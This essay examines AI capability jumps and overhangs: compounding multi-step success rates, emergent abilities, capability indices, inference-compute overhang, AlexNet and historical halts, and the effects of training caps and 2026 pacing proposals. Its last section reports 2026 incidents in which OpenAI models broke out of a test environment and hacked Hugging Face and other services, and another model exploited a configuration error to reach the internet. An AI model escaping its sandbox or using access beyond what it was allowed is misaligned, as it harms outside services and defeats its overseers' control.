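The jump is larger at σ = 1/2 than at σ = 2 on all of these scales. At σ = 2, output starts at 30.25 and ends at the same 100, and the score on the hard test would rise only from 38 to 67 percent. We can therefore use σ to tell which of two jumps is larger, but not whether either will look dramatic.

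### A task with twenty steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model completes the task with probability p^20. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.98 lifts the success rate from 12 to 67 percent. The same change lowers the loss per step, −log₂ p, from 0.15 to 0.03 bits, and the success rate equals 2^(−20 × loss per step).

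Grading each step separately would show a rise from 90 to 98 percent. On a task with 200 steps, the same improvement would be barely noticeable, raising the success rate from practically zero to under 2 percent. To complete two thirds of those longer tasks, the model would need a per-step success rate p of 0.998.

The curve is steep, but it has no break in it. If the error rate per step halves every year, starting from 20 percent, the success rate on the 20-step task goes from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and 78 percent. People who follow the model closely would see it coming, while somebody who tried it once, gave up and came back two years later would see a leap. For a real jump within weeks, p itself has to rise within weeks, which brings us back to the inputs. (The example also assumes that the model never notices its own mistakes. A model that finds and repairs some of them does better than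 p^20.)

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models. On such a task, models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and clearly better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks as examples. Wei and colleagues, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), wrote that there were "few compelling explanations" for the pattern.

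Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the leaps came from the researchers' choice of metric. A test that accepts only a perfect answer can show a sharp rise while the probability of getting each piece right climbs smoothly, as in the 20-step task. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they found no sign of emergence under most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large test collection. For three tasks, changing the metric removed the leap in Google's LaMDA models. They also produced artificial leaps in image-processing networks. The survey disputes that the abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. It also considers their criterion for a leap debatable, because the gap between the best and worst scores had to be about 100 times the median difference.

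Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the metric, the leap can matter to users. Few people want to run a program in which only 98 percent of the lines are correct. If only a complete result has value, only the strict test measures that value. Their argument is more useful to forecasters, because a smooth measure can show that a leap on the strict one is approaching.

Later work found jumps that remain even with a smoother metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes results from Du and colleagues, who plotted ability against loss instead of model size. Models acquired certain abilities only once their loss fell below a particular level, even when ability was measured with continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites further studies that observed sharp transitions during single training runs, both in the losses on individual examples and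 in models' internal representations. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

Sharp changes of this kind are compatible with a smooth average loss. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each quite suddenly but at different times, its average loss over all text falls smoothly. A smooth graph of average loss therefore doesn't rule out the abrupt arrival of a particular skill, perhaps an important one.

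Because an ability can appear when the loss falls below a threshold, a jump in ability does not require complementary inputs. More chips, more data or a better algorithm can each push the loss below the threshold, and the ability then appears whatever σ is. But complementary inputs can make the jump broader. If a scarce input has kept the loss high for years, getting more of it may take a model past many thresholds at once, so that abilities that would have appeared one after another appear together.

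### Capability indices and training compute

Averages over many tests have risen far more steadily than scores on single tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. With q for a model's capability, h for a benchmark's difficulty and s for its steepness, the expected score is

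1/(1 + e^(−s(q − h))).

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart on this scale. On a benchmark whose difficulty is midway between two models one unit apart, the score rises from 38 to 62 percent at a steepness of 1, and from 2 to 98 percent at a steepness of 8. By Ho and colleagues' formula relating the scale to task length, GPT-5 can complete tasks about 48 times as long as GPT-4 can. The same advance can therefore appear as a gain of one unit, a large jump on a steep benchmark, or a 48-fold increase in task length.

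Ho and colleagues estimated how capability changes with training compute by comparing models that Meta trained with the same methods and data. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate comes from only twelve models in three families, and the slope in one family was only 60 percent of that in another.

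Epoch AI's newer figures for two of these families show roughly how smooth the relation is. Meta trained every model in a family on the same amount of text, about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, so compute within each family grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Model | Compute relative to the smallest in its family | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
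| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 98.4 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 1.9 | 105.6 |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 4.9 | 104.6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 10 | 113.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.8 | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 51 | 129.0 |

Models trained with ten times the compute scored about 15 points higher in the Llama 2 family and about 8 higher in the Llama 3.1 family. One of the larger Llama 2 models scores slightly below a smaller one, although the margins of error are several points wide. Nobody can plot scores against training compute for the best recent models, because their developers do not publish that figure. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out OpenAI's o1 for this reason.

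The best scores on the index have followed two fairly straight lines over time. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The best models of the older type improved by 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 166, close to the steeper line.

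When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the length doubles about every four months. Steady growth in the index can therefore accompany very fast growth in what people can hand over to a model.

The change of slope in 2024 is a reason not to rely on the trend staying smooth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. For three of the measures, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. The other three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers.

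DeepSeek's models show the one-off jump most clearly. V3 scores 133.1 on the index, and its reasoning version R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is more than the older type of model achieved in a year. At the Llama 3.1 rate, the same gain would have taken about seven times the training compute. This resembles the release of an overhang in which capable base models were plentiful and a method for training them to reason was scarce. The jump was moderate, equal to about a 2.5-fold increase in task length if the 5-point rule applies.

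A smooth index is thus a fair guide to the next release as long as developers keep increasing the same inputs in similar proportions. It is much less useful for predicting what happens when a missing input arrives, since the trend contains few such events. A change of pace is also hard to recognise quickly. Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data, and it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed.

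A single score can also fail to reflect the abilities that matter. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They point out that the narrow ones could accelerate alone if a lack of data held back the broad ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real work from its staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee. If the models fell short because they lack some skill, adding it could raise their usefulness much more than it raises their index score.

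### Many copies at once

Ability can also jump in quantity, through an overhang in the running sense. With N parameters and D tokens of text, training takes about 6ND operations and running about 2N per token. In the time that training took, the same chips could therefore generate

6ND/(2N) = 3D tokens.

The model's size cancels out of this estimate. If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text over 90 days, the same chips can then generate 45 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 5.8 million a second. That is enough to run about 580,000 copies, each writing 10 tokens a second.

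Because the number of copies is proportional to D, developers who train smaller models on more text can also run more copies for the same training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that models are shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size the Chinchilla law recommends. Some forecasts are higher than the formula suggests. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson's prediction that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies at 10 words a second. If training took 90 days, the formula would require at least 78 trillion tokens of training text to reach that number.

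The formula assumes that the chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it, which they may not be. Generating text one token at a time depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. If the chips were only a tenth as efficient at running the model, there would be 58,000 copies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so counting only operations would have missed much of the increase. A memory-based estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, and billions with efficient open ones.

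The jump is proportionally smaller than these numbers suggest. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that laboratories should spend similar amounts of compute on training models and running them. A laboratory that does so already runs older models on about as many chips as it uses for training. When training ends, switching those training chips to running models can at most double the number of copies, and any further gain has to come from the new model being better.

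That gain can still be large. If each copy attempts the 20-step task once, 580,000 copies of the old model complete about 70,000 tasks, and the same number of copies of the new one complete about 390,000. The old model needs 5.5 times as many attempts to complete the same number of tasks, which may be affordable. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the $50 to $100 cost of an hour of debugging by a software engineer with the $1 to $10 cost of GPT-5 doing the same task. At such prices, a company could pay for several failures per success if checking which attempts succeeded is also cheap.

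### Replacing a better model with more running compute

Repeated attempts and longer reasoning are two ways to replace training compute with inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much training compute developers could replace with inference compute, and vice versa, without changing the quality of the result.

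| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, which a model cannot recover by thinking longer. The last row covers little more than programming problems and formal proofs.

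The exchange also has limits. In experiments with programs that play the board game Hex, weak players could make up for a tenfold cut in training with about 40 times as much search during play. As the programs approached perfect play, the exchange became impossible. A preliminary study for the report concluded that a CES function might not fit well enough, as one would expect if σ falls to zero at the edges.

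Ruiloba Portilla provides a newer measurement from reasoning models. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the best models trained with around 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the exchange rate at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but these token counts differ only 14-fold. The difference in operations is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so need less compute per token. The comparison also mixes models from different developers, so some of the difference may come from better algorithms.

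In the same data, scores in every period stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, though that number was higher for later models. Whether a larger model gains more from extra tokens depends on the task. Of two models OpenAI released on the same day, the larger had used nine times as much training compute. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one, but on an easier test the smaller one gained more. On hard tasks, then, training and inference compute are q-complements, because better training raises the value of further reasoning.

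Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* derives a simple formula for the middle range. If twice as many copies produce twice the output, and a tenfold cut in training compute T always calls for 10^c times the inference compute I, then output must be proportional to

I × T^c.

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ is 1, as it is for effective compute. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with much uncertainty, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that implies c is between 1 and 2. With c = 1, ten times the training compute has the same effect as ten times as many copies.

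The formula holds only over a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, more inference compute adds almost nothing until someone trains a better model. Inference compute and model quality then become strong complements, so unused capacity can build up.

Long tasks reach this limit soonest. On the 200-step task, a model with p = 0.90 needs about 1.4 billion attempts per success, and one with p = 0.98 needs 57. *Agent economics* (2026) makes a similar calculation for an agent whose chance of success halves with every five hours of work. An 80-hour task would take 65,536 attempts and cost $124 million, compared with $12,000 for a person. If a better model's chance of success halved every ten hours instead, it would need only 256 attempts. Cheaper chips could hardly match that saving, because they reduce only the cost of each attempt.

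If somebody could check the work every five hours and have the agent repeat only the failed part, the same agent would need an average of only 32 five-hour runs to finish the 80-hour task. An efficient way to check partial work could therefore make an existing stock of inference compute useful without any improvement in the model.

Where such checks exist, many weaker copies together can do what no single copy could. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* argues that AI systems may contribute more to AI research than people do while the average copy is still much less capable than a human researcher. In that case, part of the gain from running many copies would come before the first human-level system, so the jump when that system arrives would be smaller.

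## Past cases and restrictions on development

### AlexNet

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main contest in image recognition with 36 percent fewer errors than the previous year's winner. It combined a network design from around 1990 with programmable graphics chips and a huge collection of labelled pictures, both only a few years old. The old design had suddenly become very useful, but the input that had been limiting it varied by year.

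AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that searches for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that Yann LeCun had built networks of much the same design in the 1990s, which banks used to read cheques. One he described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had 60 million. No chip of the early 1990s was fast enough to train a network of AlexNet's size, and LeCun would not have had enough pictures to train it on.

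In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let people use its graphics chips for other work. Few people wanted it, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li and her student Jia Deng had calculated that selecting and labelling the images with the help of undergraduates would take more than 18 years, but workers they hired through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks did it in two.

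From 2010, an annual contest used part of ImageNet. A program could make five guesses for each picture and erred if none was right. The winning error rates come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for the later years, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning method | Error rate | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% | – |
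| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Convolutional networks | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Convolutional network | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Convolutional network | 3.57% | 47% |

The new ImageNet pictures barely improved the results of support vector machines, an older statistical method. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one entered in 2012. That year's runner-up had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so the older methods had stopped improving.

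Pictures and chips had both been scarce in the 1990s, but by 2010 contestants could get both. One team trained its support vector machines on a graphics chip in 2011. The main thing missing was somebody who thought a large neural network was worth training. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, students of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, trained one on two gaming cards. They also used some newer methods, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorises less.

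This is roughly what one would expect if the three inputs were complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. But the contest didn't measure σ. That would have required entries that varied one input at a time, such as a small 1990s network trained on all of the new pictures, or a large one trained on only a few of them.

AlexNet's jump was also smaller than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it at three years of progress at the earlier rate, or at four or six years on other scales of error. All three figures are based on a trend from only two earlier contests. Most teams switched to convolutional networks in 2013, and the error rate then fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015 than it had in 2012. AlexNet started a faster trend, and most of the gain came over the next three years.

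### The age of datasets and algorithms

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for Edge, that a lack of data often holds back old algorithms. He compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six well-known advances. If he is right, the usual picture of a hardware overhang leaves out data, which is an important scarce input.

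| Year | Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Recognition of spontaneous speech | 10 years | 3 years |
| 1997 | Deep Blue's victory at chess | 14 years | 6 years |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 17 years | under 1 year |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 20 years | 1 year |
| 2014 | Near-human recognition of objects | 25 years | 4 years |
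| 2015 | Human-level play of 29 Atari games | 23 years | 2 years |

At the time of a breakthrough, the algorithm was on average about 18 years old and the dataset less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the limiting factor, and that focusing on datasets might speed up breakthroughs about tenfold.

He chose the six cases from the most publicised advances, which biases the comparison. The list leaves out large datasets that led to nothing and new algorithms that worked at once on old data. If most new datasets bring no breakthrough, the fact that each success followed a recent dataset is weak evidence about what the next dataset will do. Some of the datasets also define the task. Nobody could have reached human level on the standard set of Atari games before that set existed, so the set was bound to be fairly new when the breakthrough came.

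The ages of the algorithms depend on what counts as the same algorithm. All six systems used variants of older methods, and the changes may have mattered as much as the original ideas. The comparison also leaves out hardware, although Deep Blue was a supercomputer and AlexNet needed graphics chips. Wissner-Gross also wrote that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass standard examinations, given the right data. Language models have since passed them, but they used the Transformer, introduced in 2017, and far more computing power.

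The essay still makes it plausible that published algorithms can go unused until the right data exist. Outsiders may see this coming, because a large dataset takes years to build, as ImageNet did.

### Halts in other technologies

Wars and bans provide a different kind of test, because they can stop a technology for reasons unrelated to its difficulties while its inputs keep improving. If overhangs are common, progress should be unusually fast once the halt ends. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs, mostly from a database with 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies of sudden progress. He found no good example in which an outside cause halted a clear trend and better inputs then drove rapid growth back to it.

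Among past cases, the land speed record came closest to an overhang. It hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The first jet car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress halted again. Even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, so we may not learn much from this case about an industry in which many companies are ready to spend far more.

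Progress in optical cables matches the expected curve better, but it halted for technical reasons. Most new generations of cable needed one important change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Heninger sets this case aside because he is interested in government bans. It is still one of the better examples for the wider question of overhangs, because each of the three changes was of little use without the other two.

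Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, ended completely, at a time when industry was making great progress. Heninger found no usable data on the cost of alcohol, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. In a LessWrong discussion of the article, someone proposed the growth of the US navy between the world wars as another example. The reply was that the other great powers' navies show no such pattern, and that the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

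Heninger doesn't count how many cases in this search were real tests, in which an outside cause stopped a technology while an important input kept improving. If there were only a few, the lack of a clear surge is weak evidence. He also gives reasons to expect few surges. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely, and investors and skilled people leave a field that a ban has made unattractive. When American biologists ended their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines.

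A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that AI differs from most technologies, in which progress depends on research into the technology itself and a ban stops that research. In AI, the commenter argued, the limit may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses the most advanced models. Heninger's article partly answers this objection. Racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so a halt in racing did not slow the engines' development, but AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips. A long ban could therefore slow progress in chips as well.

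### A two-year cap on training compute

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman sets out two conditions for a restriction on AI development to cause a later surge in progress. The restriction has to end suddenly, or laboratories have to find a way around it. Progress must also be able to catch up, at least largely, to the level it would have reached without the restriction. If laboratories resume at their old speed, a two-year restriction delays progress by two years and causes no surge.

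A limit can end suddenly if it expires, if a condition for ending it is met, or if a court strikes it down. A government may also drop it because a foreign competitor alarms it, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the United States in 1957.

Suppose a government bans training runs larger than the largest so far, then lifts the ban after two years. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, the gap at the end is 16-fold. In the two families of Meta models discussed earlier, a 16-fold increase in compute corresponds to roughly 10 to 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 8 to 16 months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The estimate comes from older models and leaves out any change in algorithms.

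The table shows how σ affects the factor by which output rises when the cap ends and laboratories immediately use all the chips available. Output is a CES function of training compute and algorithm quality, with equal weights. Both inputs start at 1 and, without the cap, grow fourfold a year, so output would reach 16 after two years. Estimates of actual progress in algorithms range from about threefold to tenfold a year.

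| During the two years | Compute available at the end | Algorithms at the end | Jump at σ = 1/2 | Jump at σ = 1 | Jump at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep accumulating | 16 | 16 | 8.5 times | 4 times | 2.6 times |
| Chip production slows as well | 4 | 16 | 3.4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Experiments also capped, algorithms lag | 16 | 4 | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Experiments also capped, algorithms stand still | 16 | 1 | 1.9 times | 4 times | 6.3 times |

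If chips keep accumulating and research goes on as usual during the cap, output jumps most at repeal when the inputs are complements. At σ = 1/2, better algorithms raise output only from 1 to 1.9 while the cap is in force, so the cap is very effective and most of the gain comes after repeal. At σ = 2, output reaches 6.3 despite the cap, so the cap is less effective and the jump at repeal is smaller. The cap's length also matters more with complements. After a three-year cap, the jump would be 32.5-fold at σ = 1/2 but only 3.2-fold at σ = 2.

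On this scale, output at σ = 1 is the square root of effective compute, which would itself jump 16-fold. If an algorithm's gain grows with scale, as the Transformer's seems to, the result would be closer to the σ = 1/2 column.

If the cap reduces demand for chips, so that the stock only doubles each year, compute can increase only fourfold when the cap ends. The jump is then smaller at every value of σ. Algorithms remain ahead of compute, and the rest of the gain arrives only as fast as factories can deliver chips.

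A cap on experimental compute changes the effect of σ. In the table, the cap slows algorithmic improvement over two years from 16-fold to fourfold, and the jump is then the same at every σ. The jumps are equal because the numbers chosen take compute from a quarter of the level of algorithms to four times that level, which leaves the imbalance equally large but reversed. If algorithms don't improve at all, the immediate jump is smallest when the inputs are complements, because there are no better algorithms to run on the new compute.

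If algorithms then return to their old trend, there is a further gain. In the case where they have merely lagged, it is 2.5-fold at σ = 1/2 and 1.8-fold at σ = 2. How soon it comes depends on a separate elasticity, between research labour and experimental compute. With equal weights, the same staff and 16 times the experimental compute, research input rises 1.9-fold when this elasticity is 1/2 and 6.3-fold when it is 2. At 1/2, a laboratory that had built up a large AI workforce during the cap, but had little compute to test its ideas on, would gain much more than one with its old staff.

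Algorithms might lag even without a cap on experiments. Stein-Perlman doubts that laboratories that cannot enlarge their models would put more effort into better methods. He thinks that people who build large training runs cannot easily switch to devising algorithms, that money does not limit algorithmic research, and that laboratories would already have made any easy improvements. Some algorithms also work only at large scale, so researchers under a cap could not find out how good they are.

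It is harder to say whether chips would keep accumulating. Heninger expects less demand for them during a pause, but under a cap on training, companies could still sell access to existing models. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies are far from making full use of the AI they already have. It cites Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis research which found that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours by August 2025. If customers can use much more of today's AI, companies will keep buying chips to serve them, and those chips will be available for training when the cap ends. With chips as scarce as they were in 2026, customers would probably use much of any capacity freed from training.

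Those chips also matter for an overhang in the running sense, because a cap on training does not limit how many copies of a model can be run. If the stock of chips grows 16-fold in two years, the number of copies can grow by the same factor, though gradually.

### The dispute over pauses

People who think pauses make later progress more sudden worry about lost time as well as a growing stock. With steady progress, safety researchers have two years to study models that become a little more capable every few months. If progress stops for two years and then leaps, they spend those years studying old models and then face much stronger ones at once. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because models then most closely resemble the dangerous ones. A cap also lets weaker laboratories catch up with the leaders, so more of them may be ready to start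 large runs when it ends.

However, catching up may be much harder than buying chips. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 the year before, since its staff learn from each run. Better models also help with research, generate useful data, bring in revenue and attract investors. A pause interrupts all of these, so Stein-Perlman expects a result somewhere between full recovery and growth that only resumes at the old rate, though he does not claim to know where. A partial surge is plausible enough to plan for, because experience with large runs takes longer to acquire than chips do.

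Even if AI fully caught up after a two-year pause, no ability would arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. But the pause would remove the chance to learn from the models in between. Whether a pause is worth that loss depends on how much safety researchers can do without those models, which can't be determined from the elasticity of substitution.

Governments can also avoid a sudden jump in training compute by raising a ceiling gradually instead of lifting it all at once. If a ceiling stays fixed for two years while the compute available for training grows fourfold a year, a 16-fold gap opens between them. If the ceiling then rises eightfold a year while available compute keeps growing fourfold, the gap halves every year and closes in four years. Training compute grows faster during those four years than it did before the ceiling. This works only if nobody evades or repeals the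 ceiling in the meantime.

### Pacing and the pauses of 2026

In 2026 the argument moved from hypothetical bans to what AI companies should do. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The National, he wanted to slow AI progress enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up, but not halt it. In a second part, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time for an agreement with China.

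Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also rejects a pause, because developers could resume in a worse position than when they stopped. He describes pacing as developing AI faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot keep up. That would in principle avoid the sudden release, but he says nobody has yet settled what pacing means in practice.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 companies use at most 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable, with independent auditors checking the limit. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they want governments to use to set up something more durable. In their example of a company today, the share is 64 percent. If such a company suddenly went back from 15 to 64 percent, its compute for this work would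 rise 4.3-fold, however long the cap had lasted. Under a fixed limit on the size of training runs, the gap would instead grow fourfold every year. The share cap still lets algorithms fall further behind over time, and the total stock of chips keeps growing because the rest of the compute goes largely to customers and safety work.

Foreign rivals affect how likely a government is to drop a restriction suddenly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. Each step in capability also takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than that share suggests. If compute grows fourfold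 a year, giving up three quarters of it sets a company back one year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, likewise thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both are right, a government would have less reason to drop a restriction suddenly.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule under which companies keep building models but release them later. Capability would grow inside the laboratories as before. With a constant six-month delay, the public would only see each model six months later, but if the rule ended suddenly, six months of progress would appear at once without any change in the inputs.

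Actual pauses in 2026 were short and followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold after those two weeks, while smaller runs continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, describes pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

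In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause of 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Competition makes longer voluntary pauses unlikely. Every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

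As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published data on whether either company caught up afterwards. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but this does not show whether it later made up the time.

We can't learn much from the pauses because they were so short. Training compute that grows fourfold a year increases by about 4 percent in eleven days and 5 percent in two weeks. Two weeks of progress at the recent pace is about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the margin of error for a single model can be several points. Companies also release models at irregular intervals, so a two-week delay could go unnoticed. The pauses were also partial, and OpenAI used the time to rebuild its security, which may have sped up or slowed later research. A halt of all frontier training would probably have to last several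 months before anyone could distinguish catch-up growth from these other factors.
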